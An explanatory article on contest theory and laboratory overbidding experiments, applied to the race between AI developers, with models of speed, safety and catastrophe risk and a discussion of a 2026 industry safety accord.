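# What laboratory contest experiments predict about overinvestment in AI capability races

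## What counts as overinvestment in a contest

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to improve their chance of winning a prize. Examples include patent races, lobbying campaigns, promotions and wars. Since the late 1980s, economists have staged contests in the laboratory, where volunteers spend small sums to try to win a larger one. In most of these experiments, the volunteers spend more than game theory predicts for players who care only about expected money. Companies are now spending heavily to be first with more capable AI systems, which raises the question of whether they will overspend in the same way. Experimenters designed almost none of these studies with AI in mind, so anyone who applies them to AI developers has to argue by analogy, and must first specify the level above which spending counts as overinvestment.

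### Three rules for choosing a winner

In a contest, unlike an ordinary auction, the losers pay too. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) describes three standard rules for how spending determines the chance of winning.

In a lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. In a raffle, for example, someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets sold has a 30% chance of winning, and nobody gets a refund on a losing ticket.

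In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins for certain and everyone pays what they bid. Suppose two firms lobby for a single broadcasting licence and the official gives it to whichever spends more. The other firm loses everything it spent, even if it spent only one dollar less.

In a rank-order tournament, the prize goes to the contestant with the best performance, where performance is effort plus luck. For example, two salespeople might compete for a promotion that goes to whoever sells more. Working harder raises a salesperson's total, but so does a large order that comes in by chance.

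The lottery contest and the all-pay auction are two cases of one formula, in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to their spending raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the lottery, which most experimenters use. In the lottery, a player who spends twice as much as a single rival wins two times in three. With a power of 2, the same player wins four times in five. At a power of 0, spending has no effect on who wins, and as the power grows without limit, the contest approaches the all-pay auction.

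### The equilibrium of the lottery contest

Experimenters compare their subjects' behavior with the predicted Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, sets out this equilibrium for n identical, risk-neutral players and a prize worth V. Risk-neutral players care about the average amount of money they will end up with, not how much it varies.

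Take one player who spends x while the others together spend S. The player wins with probability x/(x + S), so the expected payoff is

V · x/(x + S) − x

One more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by S/(x + S)², and it costs one unit. The player should go on spending until the gain from another unit has fallen to its cost:

V · S/(x + S)² = 1

Since the players are identical, look for an equilibrium in which all of them spend the same amount. Then S is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Putting these into the condition gives V(n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1, and solving for x gives

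x* = (n − 1)V/n²

There is no other equilibrium, with equal or unequal spending.

With four players and a prize of 120, each spends 3 × 120/16 = 22.5, for a total of 90. Each wins one time in four, so each player's expected prize is 30 and expected profit is 7.5. No player can raise their expected profit by changing only their own spending. If the others stay at 22.5, a player who raises spending to 30 wins about 31% of the time and makes 6.9 on average, while one who cuts spending to 15 makes 6.8.

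The same condition gives a player's most profitable spending when rivals are not at the equilibrium. If the other three spend 30 each, it is about 13.9, well below the equilibrium level of 22.5. In this contest, a player who cares only about money therefore has a reason to spend less when the others overspend.

### How much of the prize competition uses up

Dissipation is total spending by all competitors as a share of the prize's value. (The literature usually calls it rent dissipation, a "rent" being a gain that somebody captures without having produced it.) In the example it is 90/120, or 75%. For any number of players in the lottery contest it is (n − 1)/n, which rises as players join:

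| Players | Each spends | Total spending | Dissipation | Expected profit per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 80 | 67% | 13.3 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 90 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 108 | 90% | 1.2 |

(Equilibrium of a lottery contest with a prize of 120.)

As the number of players grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. This happens because each new raffle ticket lowers the chance that any existing ticket wins, including those the buyer already holds. Someone who owns half the tickets therefore gains less from buying another than someone who owns a tenth, whose purchase mostly lowers other people's chances.

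Players fare worse in the all-pay auction, where they expect no profit. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) starts from the fact that no set of fixed bids can be an equilibrium, because a rival can slightly outbid any bid and a player who expects to lose would do better to bid nothing. Players therefore have to randomize their bids. With two players, each is equally likely to bid any amount between zero and V. With more players, low bids are more likely, and each of the n players bids V/n on average. Total spending therefore averages exactly V, however many players compete.

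That is an average, and two players who each draw a bid between 0 and 120 will together spend more than 120 about half the time. Rivals can therefore spend more than the prize is worth in a single contest even when they all play rationally. Hillman and Samet also show that the average total is less than the prize when players dislike risk.

Recent theory covers more cases but has not settled on one figure. *Search Contests* (2026) includes the case of firms developing prototypes for a sponsor who rewards the best design. If the firms can keep trying for as long as they like, their total spending equals the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) considers two players who meet in a sequence of battles, where the record of wins and losses determines the overall winner. It proves that dissipation is never complete if some finite run of battles can decide the contest.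 In a rank-order tournament, a wider spread of luck makes a little extra effort less likely to change the result, so less effort is worthwhile.

The rational amount to spend on a prize of 120 therefore depends on the type of contest. If four players spend a total of 120, that is a third above the equilibrium in a lottery contest but equal to the equilibrium in an all-pay auction.

### Three benchmarks

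The equilibrium is one standard for judging whether competitors spend too much. Spending above it is overbidding, and the overbidding rate is the excess divided by the equilibrium spending. If the four players in the example spend 27 each instead of 22.5, the rate is 20%. If the rate is above one third, the four players together spend more than the prize is worth and lose money on average.

A second standard is the competitors' joint optimum, the spending that would leave them best off as a group, which is zero when the prize is fixed. If none of the four players spends anything and chance picks the winner, each still wins one time in four and expects 30 instead of 7.5. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that identical rivals would all gain from a ban on spending, because each pays only to keep the chance they would have had anyway. They cannot reach this outcome by acting separately,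 because when nobody else spends, a single player can take the whole prize for a tiny sum.

By this standard the equilibrium itself is wasteful, because four rational players waste 90 out of 120 even without error or spite. The laboratory finding concerns spending above that equilibrium level. A claim that a race leads to "overinvestment" could refer to either kind of waste, so it is ambiguous unless the speaker names the benchmark.

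The social optimum also counts effects on people outside the contest. Whether it lies above or below what competitors spend depends on what the spending produces. Lobbying for a monopoly produces nothing of value to outsiders, so a planner would stop it, but Sheremeta notes that a planner may want more research in a patent race. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2017), in *Productive and unproductive competition*, put both cases in one model. They separate V, the value of winning to the winner, from T, the value of the result to society, and sort contests by the ratio of T to V. The ratio is negative for lobbying that secures an inefficient law, zero for a fight over who owns an existing asset, and above one for an invention that stays useful after its patent expires. Their model also allows for the chance that nobody wins, as when a research problem proves too hard.

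Whether a given level of spending is too high depends on how much success is worth to society. In one example, two firms compete for a private prize of 120. Each firm's chance of winning is its own spending divided by the sum of both firms' spending and 45, where the 45 represents the difficulty of the problem. In equilibrium each firm spends 22.5, for a total of 45, and there is an even chance that one of them succeeds. If success is worth 80 to society, the best total is 15, so the firms spend three times too much. If it is worth 180, the best total is 45, which is what they spend. If it is worth 320, the best total is 75, so the firms spend too little even though their behavior hasn't changed.

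In this case, the firms' joint optimum is about 28 instead of zero, because research raises the chance that there is a prize to win. If success is worth 120 to society, the same as to the winner, the social optimum is also about 28, so the firms still overspend. Part of what each firm gains from its spending comes from lowering its rival's chance of winning, which Guerra and colleagues point out has no value to anyone else.

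Waste is also distinct from danger, since duplicated research can waste money without making an accident more likely, and an inexpensive project can be run recklessly.

### AI development as a contest

AI development can be treated as a contest because the money a developer puts into a training run or a research team is gone whether or not the result beats the competition, and because there are gains from arriving first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a contest, with computing power as the main input and a commercial prize that goes, partly by luck, to the labs that arrive earlier. Gan distinguishes the pace that would maximise the labs' joint payoff from the social optimum, because the joint payoff leaves out the gains to customers and the losses to people outside the labs.

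In an innovation tournament, firms pay for research and the best result wins. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) cites a proof that such a tournament is strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest whose prize depends on the players' efforts. Results about one therefore apply to the other.

AI races resemble the baseline contest less closely in two other respects. First, some of the spending is recoverable. In Gan's model, the chips that do research can also serve paying customers, so a developer that falls behind still owns something useful. Second, several AI companies can earn money at once, while the baseline assumes an indivisible prize, which Dickson and co-authors observe is often a poor assumption for real contests. The baseline calculation can still apply to a shared market, because, as Corchón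 points out, a player's probability of winning can equally be read as a share of the prize. For a risk-neutral firm, a quarter of a market worth 120 is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of the whole market. This equivalence does not establish whether people compete as hard for a share as they do for a win.

The more serious difficulty is that the prize grows with the research. Better AI systems create new markets, so the size of the prize depends on what the competitors have already spent. Corchón allows for this by letting the prize equal a fixed sum plus some fraction of total effort, and finds that equilibrium spending rises with the fraction. In the four-player example, suppose that every unit anyone spends adds half a unit to the prize. Each player's equilibrium spending doubles to 45. Together they spend 180 on a prize that has grown from 120 to 210, so dissipation is 86%. An observer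 who took the prize to be a fixed 120 would calculate an overbidding rate of 100% and conclude that the players were irrational, even though all four were spending the equilibrium amount.

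## Setting the baseline with rational-actor models of AI races

Several economists have modelled AI races between firms or governments that make no mistakes and take no pleasure in winning. Even these competitors usually go faster than they would if they set their pace together, and in some of the models they keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. A race that looks reckless is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI developers behave like laboratory subjects. If they do, the effect adds to what these models predict, and its size depends on which model is used as the baseline.

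### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that must split limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but delays its arrival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model a similar trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*.

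If the industry's total resources stay fixed while the number of firms grows, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected value from reaching AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms still race to reach it.

Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026) that firms stay in the race because dropping out would not protect them. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this view, an executive who warns about AI while investing billions in it could be acting rationally, and could sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

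Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can fund more safety work alongside its capability work, but it increases the risk when there are more firms than that. An industry with few firms could therefore attract more money than contest theory predicts and be safer as a result. However, the firms in this model choose only how to split their resources between safety and capability. A developer that overspends because it wants to win might also shift its split towards speed, which would increase the risk.

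Other assumptions reverse the effect of adding competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how tightly to restrict a new technology, rather than how to divide a budget. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps its owner in a Tullock contest, but they also make a catastrophe more likely. The risk depends only on the least cautious player. Two rivals are more reckless than a single developer, but adding a third or fourth makes everyone more careful, provided they value winning less than avoiding a catastrophe.

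This is because the gain from a slightly stronger technology is proportional to (n − 1)/n², the same fraction that determines how much each player spends in the lottery contest. It falls from 1/4 with two players to 3/16 with four. As rivals join, a small advantage becomes less likely to decide the winner, while surviving is worth almost as much as before.

Polborn also finds that all players end up equally reckless, even if they care about winning to different degrees. Anyone more cautious than the most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer. The player who values victory most therefore determines how cautious the others can be. In such a race, joy of winning in one developer would be enough to affect how cautious all of them are.

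### Two reasons to hurry

Gan's quantitative model of the race covers a "takeoff" period, which begins with an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A larger share gets a lab to the end of this period sooner, but it leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate before the systems become powerful. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

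The labs split half of the industry's final value equally, whatever order they finish in. One lab wins the other half as a prize. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

In the baseline case of Gan's model, the racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut research to 0.06% of computing power, extend the time to finish to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. Gan assumes the 50% and takes the other two racing figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts. The model calculates the figures for the common rule from these inputs.

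A lab with a research share of 0.06% can still make progress, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. Over 69 months it grows almost 3,000-fold, so a lab that goes slowly has far more of it for later research. The labs' payoffs leave out anything they earn from customers along the way, and including those earnings could change the pace the labs would jointly prefer.

Two forces separate racing from the common rule. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the shared hazard: a catastrophe costs all three labs equally, so each bears only a third of the expected loss that its own haste adds. Consider a lab deciding whether to accept one more month of delay. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because money is worth less later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. Since the lab counts only a third of the benefit to the industry,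 it accepts the delay only if the month cuts the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (The hazard here is the accumulated risk over the whole period, which is close to a probability when it is small.)

Under a common rule, the labs count the whole hazard and nobody's odds of winning change. They accept any month of delay that cuts the hazard by at least 0.25%. Removing one force at a time gives two cases in between:

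| Case | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Months | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Shared hazard, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(Three labs in Gan's baseline; the 37 months follow from his formula for arrival dates.)

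The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which change is made first. The probability is 75% under racing, 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

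The order matters because the two forces multiply. Sharing the hazard among three labs triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Quoting the 91% alone therefore attributes to the contest everything the two forces do in combination. For the same reason, a small bias towards winning would affect a lab's willingness to wait three times as much as it would if the lab counted all the hazard it added.

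The split also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. If the racing labs run a 25% risk instead of 75%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%. The gap also shrinks to 21 points. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push the labs past a 50% research share, so the model can explain the race without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10%. He argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than general estimates of AI risk, but someone who applied the survey figure to it could not use this model to blame the race on competition for the prize.

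### What the fitted contest conceals

Nobody has measured the strength of the contest in this model. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research. At that pace, one more month of delay would cut the hazard by 8.3%, and labs that weren't competing would accept any delay that cut it by more than 0.75%. He then makes the contest just strong enough to account for the difference. If labs are racing partly because their leaders want to win for its own sake, he would be counting that motive as a commercial incentive.

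For example, suppose that winning gives the head of a lab as much satisfaction as the prize money. The prize then makes up two thirds of what is at stake instead of half. A weaker contest, in which a year's lead roughly doubles a lab's odds, would then be enough to produce the 50% research share. In that contest, labs that cared only about money would put between 11% and 25% of their computing power into research, take 22 to 28 months, and run a risk of 53% to 66%. The rest of the speed and danger would come from joy of winning, but anyone using the fitted model would still get 18 months and 75%, and would attribute all of it to rational competition.

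Adding an overbidding rate from laboratory experiments to Gan's racing pace would therefore be a mistake, because that pace may already include overbidding. The 18 months are also poor evidence that AI labs are racing rationally. Separating overbidding from rational racing would require an estimate of a head start's commercial value that isn't inferred from how fast the labs are going.

### The White House Accord

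On September 29, 2026, the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of safety controls: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called it only "a start". The accord has no penalties and leaves open whether a law might follow.

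The accord also doesn't regulate how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model the race continues because each lab still gains as much from arriving early. The audits could reduce risk by leading labs to do more safety work, but the labs would respond by speeding up. If every lab raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly 26% to 34% of the improvement. The model cannot represent how well the auditors do their work, so these results concern only the labs' incentives.

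A lab that slowed down alone would achieve little. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to caution. In their model, its competitors should respond by slowing down, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's model, the size of the prize determines whether rivals slow at all.

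Publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow the labs in Gan's model to the pace of the common rule, because each lab's research would move all of them forward together and none could get ahead. Gan notes that real publication comes with delays and omissions, and would also help foreign competitors.

### Deploying at a loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows more directly how a rational player can go ahead with something it expects to lose by. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the second player gets a share S. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The player who deploys first expects

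(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Going first is better than going second whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 80%, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Going first is better than going second once V exceeds 12.5. But the first player profits on average only if V exceeds 37.5, and deployment benefits the two players jointly only if V exceeds 62.5. If V is 30, the first player expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20, so both want to be first. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost each player 200 instead, the upper limit would rise to 62.5 and the lower limit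 would stay at 12.5.

Players have a stronger incentive to go first if they believe their own system is safer than their rival's. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, going first also appears to reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe by 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player prefers to go first at any positive value of V. Both players can hold this belief about each other, although at most one can be right. An observer might mistake the resulting haste for joy of winning.

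Sharing the prize would help, since the suicide region in the example disappears if the second player gets 40% of the value. A penalty of 200 for an unsafe deployment, paid only by the player who deployed, would also delay deployment until it benefited the two players jointly. However, Tan accepts that nobody could put up collateral for twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

Tan's argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy. He takes the race to be under way, so he compares going first with going second. If neither player deployed when V was 30, both would get zero, which is better than losing 6, so a player who could rely on the other to wait would wait too.

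*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and develop it with maximum safety. The harm from losing control, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. A simplified version of the model shows how a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Suppose the states are equally capable and a state that races alone is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15C, so breaking the pause is worthwhile only if C is below about 2.3.

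Below that level, both states race. Above it, a mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race, because a state that pauses alone loses and is still exposed to its rival's risk. The problem is then one of trust, since each state will pause if it expects the other to. A less decisive victory makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, the critical cost falls from 2.3 to 1.3. In their full model, Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the states are nearly even. Moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause more feasible, since neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. They think the scope for a moratorium is currently limited but growing, as more people come to regard the loss of control as a serious danger.

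Rational firms can therefore race indefinitely in equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, or move too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but also that firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, so that fewer enter than would maximise their joint profit.

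### Choosing a baseline

Anyone who wants to say how far AI developers exceed the rational level has to decide how many competitors there are, how large the prize is and who bears the cost of a catastrophe. Gan's calibration gives an idea of how much depends on each choice:

| Assumption | Research share | Months | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: three labs, prize worth half the industry's value | 50% | 18 | 75% |
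| Two labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Prize worth a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Prize worth three quarters | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |

(95% is the most a lab can spend on research in the model, because safety takes the other 5%.)

The number of competitors is hard to settle because it is unclear whether to count labs that are foreign or far behind the leaders. Going from two labs to four raises the share of computing power spent on research from 11% to the maximum. That calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In Polborn's model, each competitor is more careful when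 there are four than when there are two, as long as winning matters less than survival.

The size of the prize has just as large an effect, and outsiders can only guess at it. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value cuts research from 50% to 8%. Near the baseline, even a small error matters. A contest 9% stronger would raise research to 75%, but it would shorten the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 16 and raise the risk only from 75% to 79%. A modest bias towards winning could therefore greatly increase research spending while increasing danger much less.

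If each lab counts all the hazard it adds, including the hazard others bear, research falls to 3.1% even though the contest continues. Liability rules could move labs in that direction. A lab whose leaders already give weight to others' losses would also have a slower rational pace than the baseline, so the same observed speed would be a larger excess. If its leaders think a catastrophe is unlikely, or expect a rival to cause one anyway, the rational pace is faster and the excess is smaller.

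## Measuring how far laboratory spending exceeds equilibrium

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter sets the number of players, the value of the prize and the rule for picking a winner. These determine the equilibrium, so researchers can calculate how far the subjects' spending exceeds it. They cannot do this for AI developers, whose prize and number of competitors are uncertain. The experiments can still show how large the excess tends to be when the equilibrium is known, and how much it changes with the contest's design.

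### A contest in the laboratory

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory lottery contest in 1989. They paired subjects, changed the pairs from round to round, and gave each person $12 to spend on competing for an $8 prize. In equilibrium, each player spends $2. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) reproduces their results, which show that subjects spent $2.24 on average. This 12% overbidding rate raised dissipation from 50% to 56%.

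In a second treatment, Millner and Pratt compared their subjects with the wrong equilibrium. They made each player's chance of winning proportional to the cube of that player's spending, which gives the higher spender a larger advantage, and calculated an equilibrium of $6 each. This error made the subjects, who spent only $3.34, appear to underspend heavily. Spending $6 each cannot be an equilibrium because the prize is $8, so each player would lose $2 on average and could avoid the loss by spending nothing. Baye and colleagues prove that two players' combined spending never averages more than the prize in equilibrium, and they show that the subjects' spending was in line with the correct solution, in which players randomize.

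Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, also object that Millner and Pratt let players make successive decisions within a time limit, whereas the theory assumes that each makes a single decision without seeing the other's. In their own sessions in Amsterdam, 12 or 14 students played 30 rounds for money. In each round, the computer paired them at random and gave each of them 15 points, and they chose how many to spend on a prize worth 13. A table showed the expected earnings for every combination of bids. The computer then drew the winner, and players could look up what their opponent had spent. A session took about an hour and paid about $15.

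The equilibrium bid was 3, and the table showed that bidding more than 3 was never the most profitable choice, whatever the other player did. Subjects nevertheless bid 5.05 on average, 68% above equilibrium. Over the last ten rounds they averaged 4.50, still 50% above it.

### Thirty studies

Sheremeta's 2013 review collected 30 studies of lottery contests. Overbidding was statistically significant in 28 of them, at rates from 10% to 256%. The review lists 39 results because some studies tested several versions of the contest. The median overbidding rate is 72%, and about half the results lie between 33% and 95%.

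In the four-player contest for a prize of 120, an overbidding rate of 72% raises each player's spending from 22.5 to 38.7. Together the players spend 154.8, so dissipation rises from 75% to 129%. Each player still wins one time in four, for average winnings of 30, and so loses 8.7 on average instead of gaining 7.5.

Two players with the same overbidding rate would still make money. Each would spend 51.6 instead of 30, dissipation would be 86%, and each would make 8.4 on average. In general, n players with an overbidding rate of r dissipate this share of the prize:

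(1 + r)(n − 1)/n

They lose money as a group once r is above 1/(n − 1). That break-even rate is 100% for two players but only 11% for ten. Grouping the results in Sheremeta's review by number of players shows how often subjects exceeded it:

| Players | Results | Median overbidding rate | Break-even rate | Results with total spending above the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 51% | 100% | 3 |
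| 3 | 5 | 66% | 50% | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 90% | 33% | 11 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 230% | 11–25% | 3 |

The players spent more than the prize was worth in 20 of the 39 results, including 17 of the 21 with three or more players. Since the experimenter provides the endowment, subjects who lose money in the contest usually still go home with some, but less than if they had not competed.

Newer experiments still find spending above equilibrium. In Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), *Contests with sequential moves*, 81 students at Florida State University competed in groups of three for a prize of 240 points. They spent an average of 84.9 points each, 59% more than the equilibrium of 53.3. Each group's total averaged 255 points over 25 rounds, but fell to about 240, the value of the prize, in the last five. Sylwestrzak (2025) also found spending above the predicted level in all four versions of a contest, though it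 declined over successive rounds.

### The number of players and the size of the endowment

The 72% is the midpoint of experiments that differ in design, and Sheremeta used a regression to find out which differences matter. For contests in which subjects play repeatedly against changing opponents, the fitted equation is

overbidding rate = 0.431 × (endowment ÷ prize) + 0.204 × (number of players) − 0.411

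Each additional player therefore adds about 20 percentage points. Doubling the endowment from the value of the prize to twice that value adds 43.

Sheremeta writes that experimenters should expect an overbidding rate of about 22% with two players and an endowment equal to the prize. The equation gives 43% for this case and 22% only with one player, so the published figure appears to be a slip. The review lists eight results for this case, with rates from 25% to 105%. The equation fits Nelson and Ryvkin's later experiment better. For their three players and an endowment equal to the prize, it gives 63%, close to the 59% they observed.

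One experiment in the review, by Lim, Matros and Turocy, shows why the overbidding rate rises with the number of players. For a prize of 1,000, subjects spent an average of 325 each with two players, 302 with four and 326 with nine. Equilibrium spending fell from 250 to 99, but subjects didn't cut back, so the overbidding rate rose from 30% to 61% and then to 230%. Together, the nine players spent almost three times the value of the prize.

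The evidence behind the equation is limited. Only three of the 39 results involve more than four players, and two of those come from the same study. In both studies that compared two players with three, the overbidding rate was lower with three.

A direct test supports the idea that larger endowments increase spending. In an experiment with four players and a prize of 120, Sheremeta gave some subjects 60 to spend and others 40. Both amounts were well above the equilibrium of 22.5, so a rational player would have ignored the difference. Subjects with 60 spent 29.3 on average, 30% above the equilibrium, while those with 40 spent 21.0, slightly below it. A larger budget may leave more room for expensive mistakes. Small budgets could also explain why the two studies in which subjects could not spend as much as the prize was worth found no significant overbidding.

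In *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, Shogren and Baik (1991) gave their subjects a table of expected payoffs and found spending consistent with the equilibrium. Potters and colleagues also provided a table but still found a 68% excess, so the table alone probably doesn't explain the result. They note that Shogren and Baik had only ten pairs of subjects and kept each pair together throughout, which makes it easier for rivals to cooperate by spending less.

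Overbidding may increase with the endowment only up to a point. Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017), in *A Comment on the Endowment Effect*, fitted a curve instead of a straight line to the same 39 results. In their version, overbidding rises until the endowment reaches 1.46 times the prize (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.73) and then falls. They cite an experiment by Baik and co-authors in which subjects with a medium budget bid more than those with a low or high one. Another group received the medium budget plus money they couldn't use in the contest, and bid about as little as the high-budget group. This suggests that people who feel richer care less about winning the prize.

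The falling side of the curve is less certain than the rising side. Where the endowment was at least as large as the prize, the downward slope was not statistically significant. Chowdhury and Moffatt accept that the data also fit a curve that rises and then levels off.

Their equation shows what happens to the excess when the endowment and the number of players change:

| Endowment ÷ prize | Overbidding, two players | Dissipation, two players | Overbidding, four players | Dissipation, four players |
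|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9% | 45% | 31% | 98% |
| 1 | 48% | 74% | 88% | 141% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 83% | 105% | 154% |
| 2 | 41% | 71% | 81% | 136% |

(Lottery contests with repeated play against changing opponents.)

The equation predicts that two players with small budgets will spend slightly less than the equilibrium amount, not 72% more. For four players with an endowment of one and a half times the prize, assuming 72% would understate the predicted excess by a third.

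Applying such an equation to AI developers would require knowing how much money each could spend relative to the value of winning, and deciding what counts as an endowment. The experiments in the review don't separate the effect of having more money from the effect of being allowed to bid more, because most subjects could bid everything they had.

### Differences between countries

Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *A meta-comment on cross-cultural differences*, looked for national differences in the same data. They compared countries by fractionalization, the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic, linguistic or religious groups. When this probability was 10 percentage points higher, the overbidding rate was about 17 points lower, controlling for the number of players, the endowment and how the experimenters ran the contest. Also controlling for three other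 measures of national culture reduced the difference to 11 points.

This is weak evidence about culture. The 30 studies come from only five countries, with 19 from the United States, seven from the United Kingdom, two from the Netherlands and one each from Germany and Italy. A plot of overbidding against fractionalization is nearly flat, and the relationship appears only after the adjustments. Chowdhury and Marini warn against reading much into the result. None of the studies took place in China, so they offer no direct evidence on how Chinese developers might differ from American ones.

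The same analysis found that overbidding was 45 percentage points higher when subjects played only once. All seven one-shot results come from the United States, five of them from a single study. The regressions also weight every result equally, regardless of sample size, because many of the original studies did not report enough information to do otherwise.

### Auctions and tournaments

Changing the rule for picking a winner can remove the excess. Potters and colleagues ran four more sessions as a two-player all-pay auction, with the same prize and endowment. Subjects bid 5.96 on average, close to the predicted 6. The two players together spent more than the prize in 38% of the contests, against a prediction of 39%.

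Even so, the all-pay auction was more wasteful than the lottery contest. Pairs spent 92% of the prize in the auction, where they did not overbid, and 78% in the lottery, where they overbid by 68%. Spending can therefore be heavy even when the overbidding rate is low, if equilibrium spending is high.

Although the averages match, the bids of 43 of the 50 subjects did not fit the equilibrium pattern, in which players choose each whole number from 0 to 12 equally often. Chowdhury and colleagues report that bids in all-pay auctions tend to cluster at the high and low ends.

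Overbidding returns when there are more than two bidders. Davis and Reilly observed it in all-pay auctions with four players, although Potters and colleagues argue that Davis and Reilly's benchmark is unreliable. The subjects had limited cash, which changes the equilibrium, and an all-pay auction with more than two players has several equilibria.

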